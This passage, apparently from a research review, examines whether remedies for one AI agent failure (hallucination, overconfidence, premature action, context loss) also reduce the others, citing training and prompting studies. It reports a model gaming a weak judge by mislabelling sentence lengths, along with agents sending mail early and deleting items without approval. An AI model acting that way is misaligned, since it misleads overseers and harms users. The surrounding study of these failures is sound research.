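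The order of events would then narrow the explanations. If the publisher's agent usually skips the table description before it writes `lapsed_on`, the invented column can't have caused the skipped lookup. But the skipped lookup may have caused the invented column, or a poor summary several steps earlier may have caused both. To find out, someone has to make the agent read the table description, leave the summary as it is, and see what else changes.

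## Whether curing one failure cures the others

Remedies provide the strongest test of a common cause. If one factor produces all the failures, a remedy that acts on it should also reduce failures it wasn't meant to fix. Because the remedy can be tested on the same tasks, differences in task difficulty can't explain why several failures decline together.

A remedy that fixes only one failure may have missed any shared cause, so the most informative remedies change training, where a common cause could well lie. A remedy that fixes several failures may also reveal little about their cause. An agent that answered every request with "I don't know" would never invent a column, overrate its list or send mail too early, but it would be useless, and we wouldn't learn what had caused those failures.

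### How rewarding final answers affects abstention

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four small open models on competition mathematics, rewarding only right answers. All four then declined unanswerable questions less often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

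The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training questions with problems that another model had made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary number. On these, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table compares ordinary training with training on this mixture:

| Model | Declines unanswerable maths | Declines unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on answerable maths (MATH-500) |
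|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% |

Three of the models learned to decline to answer in mathematics, and this behavior carried over to factual questions. The transfer supports the scoring view, because changing what training rewarded changed behavior across subjects. Accuracy on other mathematics tests mostly fell by less than five points, though it fell by up to ten on one small set.

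However, the factual set contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that had learned to decline everything outside mathematics would also have scored well on it. Every training question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" when appropriate, so the models may have learned to follow that instruction. Shi and colleagues didn't measure stated confidence or tool use, so their results don't show whether the habit of answering is linked to overconfidence or skipped lookups.

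Less abstention doesn't always mean more hallucination, since a model that has learned to reason better may also make fewer mistakes. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how training affects abstention and hallucination. It concludes that reinforcement learning makes models abstain less, but the studies it cites have conflicting results on hallucination. One found that training on example answers followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucination, while either stage alone tended to increase it. Another found that reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after training on example answers.

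### Why a small reward for abstaining can get out of hand

Rewarding an agent for abstaining can fail badly as a remedy. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent that earned 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. With these rewards, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is below 5%. After training, the agent abstained on 99.9% of questions.

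*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) identifies a likely reason in GRPO, the algorithm many developers use for this kind of training. The model attempts each question several times. GRPO subtracts the average reward for those attempts from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of their rewards.

Suppose twelve attempts at a question all fail to find the answer, with six abstaining and six giving wrong answers. If abstaining earns 0.05 and a wrong answer earns 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.025. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each abstention a score of +1 and each wrong answer −1. The scores would be the same if abstaining earned a full point, so on questions like this even a tiny reward pushes the agent hard towards abstaining. When Yang and colleagues kept the division and set a penalty of a tenth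 of a point for wrong answers, agents abstained on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps. Training on an open rubric this way could cause the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues avoided the collapse by giving a larger reward for abstaining on questions that the model had rarely answered correctly before. In their preferred setting, the reward for abstaining starts at about 0.45 for a question with a 5% success rate and about 0.10 for one with a 60% rate. The training also lowers these rewards when the agent abstains more than expected. For an agent that had first learned to search from examples, wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 28%, while right answers fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

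The improvement may not extend far. When Yang and colleagues later tested the released agent on questions whose supporting evidence they had removed, it never abstained. The two studies may have recognised abstentions differently, which could explain part of this result.

### Learning to abstain and learning to look

*EchoSpec* comes closest to testing whether a remedy for answering too readily also makes agents search more thoroughly. The agents answered questions from a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, with at most four searches each. In one test, the researchers added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim but kept the passage with the right answer. An agent that stops at the copies has acted prematurely, because it could have found that passage. Repeating the claim is not strictly hallucination, since the retrieved text supports it. In another test, they removed the evidence,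 so the right response was to abstain.

The full reward deducts a tenth of a point for a wrong answer. It also pays for finding the deciding passage and for abstaining when that passage is gone. Before this stage, the agent can learn from demonstrations of successful searches. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Abstains when evidence is gone | Finds the evidence despite the false copies | Switches from the right answer to the false claim |
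|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 7.1% | 58.8% |
| Reward for right answers only | 1.4% | 15.9% | 67.7% |
| Full reward, no demonstrations | 32.5% | 9.4% | 69.4% |
| Demonstrations only | 33.1% | 21.0% | 47.2% |
| Demonstrations, then reward without the penalty | 20.6% | 28.7% | 29.3% |
| Demonstrations, then full reward | 37.6% | 25.8% | 28.9% |

The last two rows show the effect of the penalty alone. It raised abstention from 20.6% to 37.6%, but the agent found the evidence no more often and adopted the false claim about as often. An agent trained only on demonstrations found the evidence three times as often as the untrained agent but abstained less.

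Abstaining and looking things up therefore responded to different parts of the training, which counts against the idea that a penalty for errors would cure both. Yang and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour the agent already shows sometimes, and untrained agents rarely searched past the false copies. The penalty made giving up more attractive without teaching the agent to search better. A shared reluctance to pause could still exist, but removing it would not give the agent that skill.

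The extra abstention was also not very selective. The fully trained agent abstained on 37.6% of questions when the evidence was gone and on 27.8% when it was still there. Some of the abstentions when the evidence was still there may have been sensible, because the agent had not found the passage. Two rows of the table, the full reward without demonstrations and the reward without the penalty, each come from a single training run.

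### Rewarding an honest confidence figure

Overconfidence ought to be a good place to intervene. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that the penalties Kalai and colleagues propose can also be used to build rewards for honest confidence. In theory, correcting an agent's confidence should also improve its decisions about when to answer, if it bases those decisions on its confidence.

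Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that a remedy for one failure can make another worse. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to use a search tool, and its accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, rose from 18.7% to 27.4%. But on the questions it got wrong both with and without the tool, its average confidence rose from 0.86 to 0.97. Training with a tool that runs code had the opposite effect on a set of competition mathematics problems, where average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.97 to 0.87. The researchers suggest that search results are noisy and inspire unwarranted trust, whereas running code gives definite feedback.

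They then rewarded search agents for both accuracy and honest confidence. One of their rewards, which builds on earlier work with single questions, is

reward = correct − λ × (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that λ is 1 and the publisher's agent gets 60% of its lists right. If it always states 95%, it earns an average of 0.24 points per list. If it states 60%, it earns 0.36, which is the most it can get without improving the lists.

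A weakness of this formula is that it gives right and wrong answers the same reward when confidence is zero. The researchers prefer a version that gives at least 1 point for any right answer and never more than 0 for a wrong one. Rewards of this kind reduced calibration error by up to 68% and improved the AUROC by up to 17%, both in relative terms. The agents were about as accurate as those trained for accuracy alone. The higher AUROC shows that they did more than lower all their confidence figures.

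Neither reward depends on whether the agent acts on its confidence. The publisher's agent could learn to earn a higher reward by writing "60%" instead of "95%" and still send the mail. Xuan and colleagues evaluate their agents on accuracy, calibration and discrimination, none of which measures whether an unsure agent searches again or asks a question. They compare their method with MASH, a 2025 method that penalises excessive searching and, by their account, encourages abstention. This gives some reason to expect a connection between tool use and abstention, but it doesn't show that better calibration produces either.

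### Asking more questions while staying overconfident

Prompting can elicit an agent's uncertainty without retraining. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents report two numbers at every step. Action confidence is the agent's estimate of how likely its chosen action is to bring the task closer to completion. Request uncertainty runs from 0, for a request with only one correct reading, to 1, for a request that lacks critical details. If request uncertainty reaches 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification.

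They are separated because low confidence can have two sources. A shopping agent may be unsure because hundreds of shirts look alike, or because the user never mentioned a colour, and it should ask the user only in the second case.

Matsnev tested five models on shopping and simulated household tasks, and removed a detail from half of the requests. One measure of success is F1, which combines the share of questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete requests that prompted a question. The table gives averages calculated from the published results, with an imaginary agent that always asks for comparison:

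| Measure | Confidence only | Both estimates | Always asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, F1 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Household, F1 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Shopping, correct decisions about asking | 32% | 49% | 50% |
| Household, correct decisions about asking | 58% | 68% | 50% |

The second estimate clearly changed what the agents did. It also helped them distinguish incomplete requests from complete ones on household tasks, but on shopping tasks their decisions only improved to chance.

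Asking more often did not make the agents well calibrated. For GPT-5.1, calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual success) ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across three prompting methods and five benchmarks, and the model was overconfident in every combination. This is only weak evidence against a common cause, because the prompt told the agent when to ask and may not have affected whatever made it overconfident.

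The extra estimates may also lower task success. Average success over all models and benchmarks was 28.6% when agents reported confidence at each step, 27.8% when they could also see their earlier reports, and 27.0% when they estimated request uncertainty as well. Matsnev calls this "capability dilution" and argues that the estimates use up reasoning that the agents need for the task. In some failed runs, the agent debated at length whether the request was complete and then barely considered its action. But each average covers about 2,500 runs, so a difference of 1.6 points could be due to chance.

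Measuring uncertainty about the request would probably not have prevented the mistake in the publisher's mailing, because the request that remained after compaction, to email everyone whose subscription had lapsed, seemed complete. The missing column name was in the database, so the agent needed to look it up rather than ask the user.

Training may work better than prompting. Matsnev cites SAGE-Agent, a method whose reward raised a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy at clarification from 36.5% to 65.2%. This comes close to testing for a common cause, but Matsnev gives no figures for how the training affected the model's other failures.

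### Better plans without a measure of calibration

*When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) targets overconfidence earlier, when an agent judges whether its plan can work. An agent may carry out every search correctly and still fail because its plan could never have produced the evidence it needed. The paper's method, EPC-AW, uses three agents with different memories, one to plan, one to carry out the plan and one to check the outcome.

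The planner proposes nine next steps. Each agent scores them from 1 to 5, then predicts how the other two would score them. For each step, the system calculates

log(own score) − log(average predicted score from the others)

and chooses the step with the highest average over the three agents. If this differs from the planner's own favourite, the checking agent writes a warning into the planner's memory for later rounds.

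EPC-AW answered an average of 46.3% of questions correctly across six benchmarks, compared with 36.5% for a system without repairs and 41.6% for a system that could return to an earlier step and plan again.

Although the method has "calibration" in its name, the benchmarks measure only whether the final answer is right, so the gain shows that the agents solved more tasks, not that their confidence became more accurate. The formula also doesn't simply favour agreement. If all three agents rate a step at 4 and expect the others to do the same, the step scores zero. It scores higher if they all rate it at 5 but expect the others to rate it at 3, even though those predictions are wrong.

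Tests with parts of the system removed suggest that the warnings in memory matter more than the rule for selecting plans. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 36.9% without plan selection or warnings, 35.7% with selection alone and 46.5% with both. With the warnings kept but plans chosen by their plain average score, accuracy was still 42.7%. The warnings could help by correcting the planner's overconfidence, or simply by giving it useful advice about the task.

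### Admitting a failure afterwards

An agent that can't avoid a failure might at least report it. In OpenAI's confession training, which Joglekar and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model answers and then writes a separate report on what the answer should have achieved and where it fell short. A judge rewards the report only for honesty, and nothing in the report changes the reward for the answer, even if the model cheated.

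In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which a model had to alternate between sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words. The judge was a weak model that counted badly. During training, the tested model learned to fool it by adding "(12)" to sentences of other lengths, and the judge caught fewer violations in the answers. The same judge graded the confessions, in which the model reported its own violations, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model learned to report the failure honestly but continued to commit it. The researchers say that confessions report misbehaviour but do not prevent it.

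Barak and colleagues report that models are more likely to fail to confess when they broke a requirement out of confusion than when they did so deliberately. This suggests that confession is less useful against hallucination, because an agent that mistakes `lapsed_on` for a real column has no deliberate act to admit. Their evaluations included some for hallucination, but they do not discuss those results separately, so it is still unclear how well confession works for invented facts.

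The weaker results on honest mistakes have at least three possible explanations. The model may have no signal that it is wrong, as the uncertainty view suggests. It may have a signal but receive too little reward for reporting it, because the judge doesn't have the right answers and can check an admission of cheating more easily than a doubt about an obscure fact. Or the report may miss these mistakes because it concentrates on whether the answer met its requirements. Repeating the original question would help to distinguish between these explanations. If the model gives a different column name each time, it had grounds for doubt that it left out of its confession. If it always writes `lapsed_on`, better incentives for confession would probably achieve little.

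*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a 2025 method, Self-Report Fine-Tuning, that taught models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. After this training, the models were also more willing to admit hidden objectives in adversarial tests. Training a model to admit one kind of fault can evidently make it more willing to admit another, but this doesn't show that it commits either fault less often.

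### Restoring what the agent has lost

In the inbox experiment, restating the lost rule treated context loss and also made premature action rarer. This is still the clearest case of one remedy reducing a second failure. It supports the view that context loss led to premature action more than the view that the two share a cause, because restating a rule doesn't change the model's training or parameters. The count of deletions also doesn't show whether the agents hallucinated less or became less confident.

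The table sets the remedies side by side. A dash marks a missing result, which doesn't mean that nobody has tested it.

| Remedy | Failure targeted | Other failures measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable maths problems in training | Hallucinated answers | — | Three of four models declined far more often, on factual questions too |
| Adjusted reward for abstaining | Hallucinated answers | — | Fewer wrong answers, slightly fewer right ones |
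| Penalty for wrong answers in search training | Answering without evidence | Premature action | More abstention, no improvement in finding evidence |
| Demonstrations of searching | Premature action | Answering without evidence | Better searching, less abstention |
| Search tool with training | Lack of knowledge | Overconfidence | Higher accuracy, more confidence in wrong answers |
| Reward for honest confidence | Overconfidence | — | Better calibration and discrimination |
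| Separate estimate of request uncertainty | Premature action | Overconfidence | More questions to the user, still overconfident |
| EPC-AW | Overconfidence about plans | — | Accuracy up by 9.75 points, calibration not measured |
| Confession training | Unreported failures | — | More honest reports, while cheating continued in one test |
| Restating a lost rule | Context loss | Premature action | Sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13 out of 100 |
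| Memory or compaction repair | Context loss | Hallucination: —; overconfidence: — | — |
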